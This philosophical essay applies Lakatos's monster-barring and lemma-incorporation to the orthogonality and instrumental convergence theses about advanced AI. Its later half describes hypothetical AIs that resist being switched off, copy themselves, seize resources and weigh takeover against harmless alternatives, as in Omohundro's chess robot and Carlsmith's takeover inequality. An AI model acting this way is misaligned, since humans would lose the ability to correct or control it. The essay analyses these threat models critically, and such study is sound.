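# Monster-barring and lemma-incorporation in conceptual arguments about advanced AI

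## What are monster-barring and lemma-incorporation?

Monster-barring and lemma-incorporation are two ways of answering a counterexample. Someone argues that everything of a certain kind has a certain property, then meets a case that seems to belong to the kind but to lack the property. Monster-barring keeps the claim by redefining the kind to exclude that case. A lemma is a step or assumption on which a proof depends, and lemma-incorporation finds the lemma that fails for that case and makes it an explicit condition of the claim. The two can look alike because both exclude the case from the claim.

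Imre Lakatos (1963) named both moves in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the first of four articles published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1963 and 1964. His editors turned the series into a book in 1976. Lakatos argued that informal mathematics grows because people make guesses, criticise them and improve them, not by steadily adding to a stock of established theorems. His later "methodology of scientific research programmes" is a different tool, for judging a series of empirical theories by the new predictions they yield (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, 2016).

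Two much-discussed claims about advanced artificial intelligence are, like many claims in mathematics, general claims that people defend by argument and that face odd cases. The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Critics have offered counterexamples to both, and defenders have replied. No published work appears to sort those replies in Lakatos's terms, so any sorting has to rest on the text of the replies themselves. The terms are easier to understand when first applied to solids, whose faces, edges and corners anyone can count.

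### The formula and Cauchy's proof

Lakatos wrote the articles as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, between a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters. Many of the pupils' opinions come from real mathematicians, whom he quotes in the footnotes. The class is studying polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids, and looking for a relation between the numbers of vertices, or corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F). A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. The pupils try other solids and keep getting 2, as Leonhard Euler had in 1750. They guess that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra.

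The teacher then presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy devised in 1811. It has three steps.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and that its surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Edges may bend, but the only change in the count is the missing face. If the solid's total was 2, the flat network's total is 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5.
2. Draw diagonals across every face that is not yet a triangle until only triangles remain. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, and the two cancel. The cube's network has five four-sided faces and needs five diagonals, which makes 8 − 17 + 10, still 1.
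3. Take the triangles away one by one. Either one edge disappears along with the triangle, or two edges and a vertex do. The total stays the same both ways. At the end a single triangle is left, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

So the total was 1 throughout, and the solid's total was 2.

The pupils are not satisfied. Alpha doubts that every polyhedron can be stretched flat, Beta doubts that each new diagonal always creates a new face, and Gamma doubts that there are only two ways to remove a triangle. The teacher cheerfully agrees that he is not sure of any of it. Alpha protests that they started with one conjecture and now have three. The teacher thinks this is the purpose of a proof, which he defines as a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller conjectures, called lemmas, and so gives critics more claims to challenge.

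Gamma raises the first objection by taking a triangle out of the middle of the cube's network, like a piece from a jigsaw puzzle. This removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the third lemma is false as it stands, though the formula is still true of the cube. Lakatos calls such a case a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the argument, while a global counterexample refutes the conclusion. One case may do both, and the rest of the classroom discussion depends on whether a given solid refutes a step or the conclusion.

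The teacher repairs the lemma by adding the word "boundary", so that only boundary triangles may be removed. Gamma then finds an order of removal in which the eighth triangle is on the boundary, but removing it takes away two edges and no vertex and leaves two disconnected triangles. The teacher says he could save face by claiming that by "boundary triangle" he had meant one whose removal does not split the network. He declines because he thinks it dishonest to change a position with a sentence that begins "I meant". Instead, he openly states a new lemma, that the triangles can be removed in some order that does not alter the total before the last one. Kappa rightly remarks that this sounds much less obvious than the old lemma, but everyone can now see what the proof needs.

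### Three solids that break the formula

Local counterexamples damage only the proof. Three solids from the dialogue damage the formula too.

| Solid | V − E + F | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow cube: a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Stretching flat |
| Picture frame: four bars joined at slanting corners around a hole | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Stretching flat |
| Crested cube: a large cube with a smaller one on its top face | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Dividing into triangles |

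The surface of the hollow cube consists of two separate cubes, one inside the other, and each contributes 2. Removing a face from one leaves the other closed, so the rubber will not lie flat. Simon Lhuilier, who published this solid in 1812–13, got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw crystals enclosed in larger translucent ones.

The picture frame fails at the same step for a different reason. Alpha explains that the polyhedra that stretch flat after losing a face are exactly those that one could pump up into a ball. A rubber picture frame would inflate into a ring, like an inner tube, and cutting out one face would not remove the hole, so the frame cannot be stretched flat.

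The crested cube does pump up into a ball, and its surface does stretch flat. Cauchy's proof fails when the faces are divided into triangles, because the top of the large cube is now a ring-shaped face around the foot of the small one. The first diagonal from an outer corner of the ring to an inner corner adds an edge but no face, since it slits the ring open without dividing it in two. After an ordinary face is removed, the flat network's vertices minus edges plus faces total 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but the proof requires 1. The first diagonal across the ring lowers the total to 16 − 25 + 10 = 1, and the remaining steps leave it unchanged, as Cauchy intended. The last triangle therefore gives 1 even though the flat network started at 2.

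### Giving up, or redefining the polyhedron

Gamma first responds to the hollow cube with what Lakatos calls the method of surrender. Gamma argues that a single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, so the class should scrap both the conjecture and the proof and start again elsewhere. This reasoning is logically sound, at least about the conjecture, but the teacher objects that Gamma throws away too much. The proof failed to establish the conjecture, but it connected the formula with the behaviour of rubber sheets, and anyone who drops it at this point never finds out why the formula holds for so many solids.

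Delta, at the other extreme, says that the class has proved the theorem, so the fault must lie with the counterexample. He calls the pair of nested cubes a monster, not a polyhedron. Gamma had taken a polyhedron to be a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, which was the textbook definition of the time. Delta replies that a polyhedron is a surface, a system of polygons, and that the nested cubes are therefore two polyhedra. Alpha accepts this definition for the sake of argument and offers two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form one connected surface with a total of 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta then requires that exactly two polygons meet at each edge, and adds another clause to exclude tetrahedra that touch only at a vertex. Gamma produces a spiky solid with twelve star-shaped faces, which he calls the urchin and which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6, and Delta redefines "polygon".

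The next counterexample is a picture frame, which meets every definition so far. Delta excludes it by adding a condition that, through any point in space, at least one plane must cut a genuine polyhedron in a single polygon. The frame fails because every plane through a point in the middle of its hole cuts it in two separate pieces. The mathematician Ernest de Jonquières made the same move in 1890. Lakatos wonders in a footnote whether de Jonquières noticed that his definition also excludes some dented solids without holes. A clause written to exclude one counterexample can easily exclude other cases by accident.

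Alpha suggests, with some sarcasm, that Delta save himself further trouble by defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. Under that definition the theorem can have no counterexamples, but it also gives no information about any solid. Ludwig Schläfli did something similar in 1852, when he rejected the urchin because it does not satisfy the formula, although he accepted star-shaped solids in general.

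The teacher admits that he never defined "polyhedron" and had assumed that everyone would recognise one. Delta can therefore complain, with some justice, that his critics are the ones who changed the word's meaning: "I do not contract concepts. It is you who expand them." Lakatos calls widening a term beyond its earlier use concept-stretching. It can create a counterexample where there was none, and he reconsiders the case for monster-barring in the last of the four articles. In the first, the teacher concludes that the method is always ad hoc. Delta produces each definition after seeing the solid that it excludes, then presents it as what the word meant all along. The sentence "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" keeps its wording while its content shrinks, and nobody examines the proof.

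### Listing exceptions and reinterpreting them

Beta wants to be more honest than Delta, so he accepts that the hollow cube and the picture frame are polyhedra and that the formula is false of them. He calls them exceptions and restricts the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. This is the piecemeal form of exception-barring. When the teacher asks about the joined tetrahedra, Beta apologises and adds "multiple structure" to the list. He has no way of knowing when the list is complete. The crested cube, for example, has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure and still gives 3. In the actual history, Lhuilier and his editor Joseph Gergonne believed they had listed every exception, but they had missed the joined tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel described twenty years later.

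Another pupil, Sigma, sees no need to amend anything, because he thinks some propositions are true in principle and still have exceptions. Downing's *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, a catalogue of the moves in the dialogue, treats this as a separate position called exception-acceptance. It differs from Beta's method because Beta gives up the sentence that turned out to be false.

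Under pressure, Beta tries a bolder version. Most of the solids that had suggested the formula were convex (without dents or holes), so he retreats to "all convex polyhedra satisfy the formula". Lakatos calls this strategic withdrawal. The new claim excludes the hollow cube, the frame and the crested cube, so none of them refutes it. But it also needlessly excludes many solids that satisfy the formula. Take an octahedron, which has eight triangular faces, and push one corner inwards until it lies just beyond the plane of its four neighbouring corners. It is no longer convex, but it still has 6 vertices, 12 edges and 8 faces, so the total is still 2.

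The teacher's deeper objection is that Beta chose convexity without consulting the proof. Beta answers that he has restricted the lemmas along with the conjecture, and that they will all be true for convex solids. He may well be right, but he could have said the same whatever the lemmas were, and he still cannot explain which feature of a convex solid makes the formula hold.

Rho, who speaks next, refuses to exclude any case. He thinks that only interpretations can be monstrous, and that a trained eye will see that each supposed counterexample obeys the formula. Lakatos calls this monster-adjustment. Rho says that the crested cube's small cube is soldered to the large one by hidden edges, which run from the bottom corners of the small cube to the top corners of the large one. Counting these edges turns the ring-shaped face into four ordinary ones, so the total is 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. He treats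 the urchin in the same way, counting 60 triangles where Gamma had counted 12 stars, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

Both recounts are correct. One can describe the urchin as a solid with triangular faces, and Alpha is willing to treat that description as equal to his own. But he asks why Rho admits only the description that agrees with the theorem, when the other fits the same object and refutes it. Rho's only answer is that healthy minds see triangles. The method also has no natural limit. Ludwig Matthiessen, who used it seriously in 1863, claimed that he could find enough hidden edges and faces to make any polyhedron fit the theorem, including those with tunnels and cavities. No possible solid could refute that claim, so it has much the same problem as Delta's after Alpha's joke.

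### Making the broken step a condition

Unlike Delta, the teacher grants that the picture frame is a polyhedron and that the conjecture is false. He then finds that the frame breaks the first step of the proof, because it will not stretch flat. So he writes that step into the conjecture as a condition. He calls a polyhedron "simple" if, after a face is removed, the rest can be stretched onto a plane, and he now claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. The condition also excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the urchin, although nobody had them in mind when framing it, and it still allows the dented octahedron.

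Alpha replies with the crested cube, which is simple and gives 3. The teacher is unruffled. His improved conjecture is false, but his method of improving conjectures tells him what to do next, which is to go through the proof again and look for another bad step. Beta points to the second one and expects a new condition that all faces be triangles. That would be a poor choice, since it would throw out the ordinary cube. What the ring-shaped face refutes is a narrower assumption, that a diagonal always cuts a face into two pieces. Faces of which this is true are "simply-connected", and the theorem becomes:

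*All simple polyhedra with simply-connected faces satisfy V − E + F = 2.*

This is lemma-incorporation, and Beta's slip shows that it takes care, because a condition in roughly the right place can still exclude far too much. The class also has to decide how many lemmas to include as conditions. Delta, who has just accepted the method, wants to add the third lemma, about removing the triangles in a suitable order. Gamma suspects that such an order always exists if the polyhedron is simple, and Epsilon says that he can prove it, which would make the third condition superfluous. Alpha points out that the proof also relies on triangles having three sides, which nobody wants to include in the theorem. They agree to leave out any lemma that is trivially true or follows from the conditions already stated.

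Lakatos draws no sharp line between exception-barring and lemma-incorporation, the teacher's method. His character Beta describes a range of exception-barrers. The worst list their exceptions and never look at the proof. Better ones glance at it for inspiration. The best analyse it closely to decide which cases to exclude, and their method is hard to distinguish from the teacher's. The teacher agrees that it can be sound to begin with a cautious claim about convex solids, notice later that the proof made no use of convexity, and replace it with the conditions that the proof did use. So we can conclude little from the fact that someone has restricted a claim unless we know where the restriction came from.

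### Hidden lemmas and the rules of the method

So far each counterexample to the formula has also refuted a step of the proof. Gamma now brings back a solid that the class had dismissed earlier, the plain cylinder. It has three faces (top, bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It also seems to meet both conditions of the theorem. If the bottom is removed, the rest will stretch flat. A cylinder has no vertices and hence no diagonals, so it is vacuously true that every diagonal cuts its face in two. The cylinder is therefore a global counterexample but not a local one.

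Alpha first responds that no serious mathematician would count a cylinder as a polyhedron, and Delta is delighted to find him barring monsters. Alpha then argues, more subtly, that everyone understood that the surface must stay in one piece whichever face is removed, whereas a cylinder falls apart into two discs when its jacket is removed. He says everyone also understood that each face must have at least one diagonal to draw. These were hidden lemmas, unstated assumptions on which the proof depended. The pupil Theta points out that Alpha used to mock Delta for finding a new hidden clause in his definitions after every refutation, and that Alpha is now finding hidden clauses in his own lemmas.

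Gamma agrees that the proof needs the two assumptions. He objects to Alpha's claim that they had been there from the start, because the class discovered them only through the cylinder. He proposes accepting the cylinder as a genuine refutation, stating the new lemmas publicly and adding them to the list. The cylinder then refutes a lemma as well as the theorem, and the class can deal with it in the same way as the picture frame. Whether a counterexample is local thus depends on how complete the list of lemmas is at the time.

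The article on Lakatos in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches each kind of counterexample with a remedy. A case that refutes a premise and leaves the conclusion standing calls for a better premise. If it refutes both, the premise should become a condition of the conclusion. If it refutes only the conclusion, there is a hidden lemma to find. In the dialogue Lambda puts nearly the same advice into three rules, and Omega later adds a fourth. In paraphrase:

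1. Set out both to prove a conjecture and to refute it. List the lemmas of the proof that are not trivial, and look for counterexamples to them as well as to the conjecture.
2. Given a global counterexample, discard the conjecture. Find a suitable lemma that the case refutes, and put forward an improved conjecture with that lemma as a condition. Do not dismiss the case as a monster, and make all hidden lemmas explicit.
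3. Given a local counterexample, check whether it is also global. If it is, apply the second rule.
4. Given a counterexample that is local and not global, try to replace the refuted lemma with one that the case does not refute.

Omega's rule keeps the others from doing harm. Gamma's jigsaw triangle refuted the third lemma in its original form. If the teacher had made that form a condition of the theorem, the theorem would have been true only of the tetrahedron, because every other solid has triangles in the interior of its flat network. Repairing the lemma avoided this restriction.

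Sometimes it is better to find a new proof. Gergonne's proof requires a face through which an observer could see the whole inside of the solid. Adrien-Marie Legendre's requires a point inside the solid from which one can project all the faces onto a surrounding sphere without overlap. Each proof has its own lemmas, so each proves a theorem about a different class of solids, and Cauchy's class is wider than either of the others. Mathematicians of the time mostly spoke of several proofs of one theorem. Beta thinks this is misleading, because what has been shown depends on which proof was used.

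The second rule requires the lemma to be "suitable". Gamma at first considers the word redundant, because he thinks any lemma will do if the counterexample refutes it. Lambda answers with the lemma that all polyhedra have at least 17 edges. The cylinder has two and refutes it, so making the lemma a condition excludes the cylinder. But the condition also excludes the ordinary cube, which has 12 edges, and Cauchy's proof has nothing to do with the number 17. For Lambda, a suitable lemma is one that accords with the spirit of the thought experiment. Gamma calls this psychologism, and he has a point, because two people may disagree about the spirit of a proof and have no way to settle it. They can still ask which step of the proof uses the condition and what goes wrong there without it. Without the requirement that the flat network be in one piece, the third step can end with two triangles and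 a total of 2, whereas every step still works without the requirement of 17 edges.

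## What do the two theses about advanced AI claim, and what do they assume?

An apparent counterexample may refute a thesis, refute a step in the argument for it, or do neither. To tell which, one needs the exact claim and the steps behind it. The pupils in Lakatos's classroom had both, in a short formula and a three-step proof. The two theses about advanced AI are stated in hedged, ordinary prose, usually without numbering the steps that lead to them.

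### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means to something else. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could exist with nearly any combination of intelligence and final goal. For example, a brilliant AI could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to keep calculating the decimals of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

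Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Given that meaning, his argument depends mainly on the claim that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal. A navigation program finds the quickest road to a bank equally well for a customer and for a robber, and improving the program would not change what either intends to do there. If a mind's planning is separable from its goals in the same way, making it more intelligent does not determine what it will want. Bostrom writes "more or less any" goal because he allows for some exceptions, such as very simple systems that lack the memory for complicated motives.

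The orthogonality thesis is only about what could exist. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) a goal of their choosing. He also thinks it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That may be right, but it is a claim about engineering, and the thesis could be true even if that claim were false.

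### The chess robot and its drives

The idea behind instrumental convergence is a few years older than the name. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk on the paper, he said that his favourite example, a chess-playing robot, would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources unless it was designed very carefully. It would do this without being programmed to, because it can't play chess once it is off, and because more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. Omohundro also expected such systems to improve themselves and to protect their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they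 rank outcomes.

It is not entirely clear how general Omohundro took the drives to be. He calls them universal on his web page for the paper (2007), but he writes in the abstract on the same page that "almost all systems" will protect their utility functions and that some exceptional ones will want to modify them.

The clause about counteracting is informative if it describes a default, since designers can learn from it that they will have to work to keep the drives out. It would be empty if lacking the drives were enough for an agent to be called "counteracted". That would repeat Alpha's joke of defining a polyhedron as whatever satisfies the formula. The word "explicitly" rules out this reading. If a company trains an advanced system without trying to limit its drive to acquire resources, and the system turns out to have no such drive, the case counts against Omohundro's claim because nobody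 counteracted anything. If the engineers had penalised the system for acquiring resources throughout its training, the case would not count, because his claim was about what happens without such measures.

Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that survival, unchanged final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources would each raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all such instrumental goals can be classed as forms of power. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would normally call this a drive to fill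 in tax forms.

Bostrom's paper states the thesis in a stronger and a weaker form. Leading up to the formal statement, he writes of goals that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue, but the formal statement uses "many". A thousand agents out of a million would be many, so a counterexample that casts doubt on the stronger wording may not affect the weaker one.

### The argument for catastrophe

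Bostrom uses the theses to reject two reassuring assumptions. If orthogonality is true, people cannot assume that a superintelligence will be wise or benevolent just because it is intelligent. If instrumental convergence is true, they cannot assume that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as calculating pi, will leave them alone. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. Human beings might be threats, and their bodies are physical resources. The AI might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits of pi, then turn on them once it expected to produce more by destroying them.

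This describes a danger without saying how likely it is. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offered a more specific argument in six premises. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a later version of the argument and labels its premises. In paraphrase, they are that by 2070:

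1. *Possibility.* It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant ways.
2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. *Alignment Difficulty.* It will be much harder to build aligned systems, whose goals are the ones people want them to have, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. *Power-Seeking.* Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
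5. *Disempowerment.* The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. *Catastrophe.* That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can estimate the probability of each in turn and multiply the estimates. For simplicity, Thorstad drops the conditions.

Bostrom's two theses support the two middle premises on the list but are not on it themselves. As Thorstad reconstructs it, people defend Power-Seeking by arguing that power is useful to agents with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Tarsney brings in orthogonality at the same point: training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular goal, and developers may find it hard to be sure that they have instilled the right one.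 So if most goals make power attractive, developers cannot be very confident before deployment that they have removed that attraction.

Much of the argument depends on claims outside both theses. Someone can accept everything in Bostrom's paper and still reject the conclusion because they think that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070, or that alignment will be easy. Tarsney defends a version of instrumental convergence but is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because he does not know whether alignment will be hard.

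### Wanting power, and wanting that much of it

Thorstad separates three claims that often go under the one name:

- *Goal Realization:* several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

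Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of it. Thorstad thinks the inference needs more support. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may have several goals, and a means that serves one of them may do too much harm to the others. Omohundro says his robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and the comparison fits because chess is the robot's only goal.

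Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim still. Thorstad pursues resources in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but like most people he finds world domination unappealing.

Supporters of the strongest claim often argue that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents are likely to seek that much power. Thorstad replies that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One that researchers had trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and their training covers more situations.

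Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence because it shows how a model responds to an imaginary plan, while the worry is about what a system will do in pursuit of a goal. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

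He may also be asking for more than Carlsmith's argument requires. The fourth premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. The argument also doesn't need any single system to want total control, since people might lose their power to many systems that each take a part of it. But the breadth of instrumental convergence was meant to be the reason to expect power-seeking systems among the ones people build, so a defender who relies on "some" needs another reason.

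Thorstad also points out that several recent authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. Someone using that definition could answer a counterexample by defending only Goal Realization, then rely on Goal Pursuit when arguing for catastrophe. They would be keeping the name while changing what it means, as Delta does with "polyhedron". Critics can make the opposite mistake by casting doubt on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and claiming to have refuted Bostrom.

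### The steps and the five assumptions

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the case for self-protection to a single conditional. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once it is switched off, it should try to stay on. Like Cauchy's proof, this argument relies on unstated lemmas that become visible only when someone looks for counterexamples. If the agent's goal is only to play the present game well, it loses nothing by being switched off afterwards. If it can stay on only by injuring a person it cares about, staying on may not be worth it.

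With those lemmas included, the reasoning for instrumental convergence goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal. (*Agency*)
2. The goal reaches far enough into the future for power gained now to be of use. (*Horizon*)
3. The agent acts to secure its present goal at later times. (*Persistence*)
4. For most goals in some wide range, such an agent would have a better chance of success if it survived, kept its goal and gained resources.
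5. The agent's goal resembles the goals in that range. (*Typicality*)
6. So power would probably improve the agent's chance of success.
7. By the agent's own lights, the improvement is worth what it must give up or risk to get it. (*Price*)
8. So the agent will probably seek power.

This is a reconstruction, but most of the material comes from Omohundro and Bostrom. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, so agency is part of his definition. Tarsney makes the assumption more exact by having his agents maximise expected utility. For each action, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, then choose the action with the highest total. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He also thinks that language models are not particularly agentic on their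 own, but can become so as parts of larger systems that carry out their plans.

Bostrom states the horizon assumption openly when he begins his case for self-preservation by supposing that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future". The persistence assumption is less obvious. He argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present goal, because it is more likely to work towards that goal later if it still has it. Agents do not always act on that reason. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child in a way they don't yet.

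Moving from a claim about most goals to a claim about an individual agent's goal assumes that the agent's goal is typical. The GreaterWrong wiki article *Instrumental convergence* suggests, as a rough threshold, calling a strategy convergent if at least 90 per cent of utility functions seem to recommend it. It also warns about applying such figures to any one agent. If you treasure an oak tree, you will not cut it down for wood, even though most of the other utility functions you might have had would favour doing so. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but nobody concludes that a given car will not work, because manufacturers do not arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question whether developers can select an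 AI's goals as reliably. If they cannot, it becomes more plausible that the AI's goals are typical.

Most of Bostrom's qualifications concern the assumption that pursuing an instrumental goal is worth what the agent must give up. Better cognition takes resources, and his example of an animal that does without it is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He says that even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop some technology if, for example, it has no use for it, cares too little about later benefits to invest, or has a final value that forbids it. He also imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it might go on acquiring resources forever to recheck the count, provided, he adds, that doing so sacrifices nothing that matters to the agent. Each new check is worth less than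 the one before, so even a small fixed sacrifice per check would eventually make it stop.

A defender can therefore cite Bostrom's 2012 text to say that the thesis was always about agents with goals in the future, or that power must be worth what an agent gives up to get it. Either reply would sound less convincing as a defence of Omohundro's phrase "of any design". Even Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis covers time horizon, persistence and this trade-off only through the words "wide range" and "many". A reader who knows only the formal statement will not see these conditions, although they are not quite hidden lemmas.

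### Carlsmith's lists of conditions

Carlsmith came to think that he and others had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In the 2024 essay and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he listed what must be true of an AI for it to rationally try to take power. His conditions overlap with the five assumptions but don't match them exactly.

| Assumption | Carlsmith's nearest condition | Difference |
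|---|---|---|
| Agency | Ability to plan, behaviour driven by planning, concern for outcomes | He separates being able to plan from acting on a plan |
| Horizon | Adequate time horizon | He adds that the time needed depends on how fast the AI can gain and use power |
| Persistence | Adequate execution coherence | Later behaviour must carry out the plan, whether or not the agent does anything now to ensure it |
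| Typicality | None | He asks about the motives of a particular AI, so he needs no inference from most goals |
| Price | Incentives that favour taking power | He divides it into several factors |

Carlsmith also requires that the AI's search for plans include plans for taking power. A person fetching coffee does not meet this condition, because they do not consider conquering the world to make sure they get it. The condition falls under agency, because an agent must consider a plan in order to choose it for its effects. Bostrom addresses this by focusing on superintelligence, which is more likely to notice whatever would be useful.

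The most valuable part of Carlsmith's framework is his treatment of price. He compares the AI's best plan for a takeover with its best harmless alternative, and assumes that it weighs them in roughly the way an expected-utility calculation would. One can write the comparison as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the takeover succeeds, *A* the value that the AI places on having taken over, *I* the cost, in its own eyes, of what it would have to do on the way, *F* the value of a failed attempt and *B* the value of the harmless alternative. Then takeover is rational only if

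*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

An AI could find power useful and still do better by not attempting a takeover. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI after subtracting the drawbacks of the path to it, failure is worth 0 and the harmless alternative is worth 90. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. An AI that already has its 32 paperclips and is almost sure of the count might value the harmless alternative at 99.9, and would then need a chance above 99.9 per cent.

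Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends heavily on an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. For such an AI, *p* is close to 1, and it can probably find a path that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do, so a slight preference for the result is enough to make it choose takeover. This route from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not require extreme goals, but it does require a strong assumption about capability. When takeover is harder, other motives can easily outweigh a slight preference for the result. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Conquering the world would let them check the paperclip more thoroughly, but it would take them away from home for a month, so they stay with their family and accept a little doubt about the paperclip.

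He expects people to build AIs that meet the conditions on agency and concern for outcomes, because they want assistants that can run a company or carry out a research project. He finds the argument for long horizons less clear, since many useful tasks are short, and he is least sure that the condition on incentives will hold.

### What would count against them

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Even if every AI ever built were benevolent, a brilliant paperclip-maker might still be possible. To refute the thesis, a critic has to argue that some combinations cannot exist, for instance because any sufficiently intelligent mind would have to care about other minds. Bostrom's wording, "more or less any", allows some exceptions, so the impossible combinations would have to form a substantial class. This makes the thesis hard to refute,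 but it also means that we can't infer from it which goals developers are likely to produce.

Instrumental convergence is a claim about many or most agents, so a single odd agent does not refute it. An old LessWrong Wiki entry, *Basic AI drives*, lists some odd agents under the heading "Pathological Cases", including an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and another that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. A defender does not need to dismiss these agents as monsters, as Delta would and as the heading seems to, because they can be genuine agents and still belong to a small minority.

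A class of counterexamples weakens a thesis more if it includes many possible agents or if people are likely to build them, and one can be true without the other. The GreaterWrong article treats convergence as a logical property of the space of possible agents, not as a prediction about what any laboratory will build. Agents that don't seek power might be rare in that space and still make up most of what people build, just as working cars are rare among the possible arrangements of car parts but common among those people make. That would leave the logical claim intact, but it would be a serious problem for Bostrom, who uses instrumental convergence to predict what a superintelligence will do, and for anyone who uses it to support Carlsmith's fourth premise. A defender cannot set aside a common kind of AI by saying that the thesis concerns only possible agents, then use the thesis to forecast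 what real ones will do.

A critic can also attack the thesis by finding a better strategy, without producing an unusual agent. The GreaterWrong article gives the example of paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco, which gets you there but is a poor choice when someone else sells the ticket for $400. To show that seizing resources is convergent, one must show that it serves most goals better than alternatives such as, perhaps, trading with people and respecting their property, not just better than doing nothing. According to the article, a superintelligent paperclip-maker would get more paperclips by ignoring property rights, so this criticism may fail, but it would still be relevant.

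Omohundro argued in his 2008 talk that AIs will preserve their utility functions because the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise that and not something else. He then described an agent that does best by altering its own utility function, because its utility is the length of time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. Omohundro called this agent obscure and doubted that anyone would want to build it, and it hardly counts against a claim about "almost all systems". But it does refute the reason he had just given, which makes it a local counterexample in Lakatos's terms and not a global one. That reason works only if the contents of an agent's utility function affect the outcomes it cares about solely through its later choices. Once that assumption is explicit, one can look for less contrived agents that violate it, such as one whose potential partners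 will refuse to deal with it unless it changes its goals.

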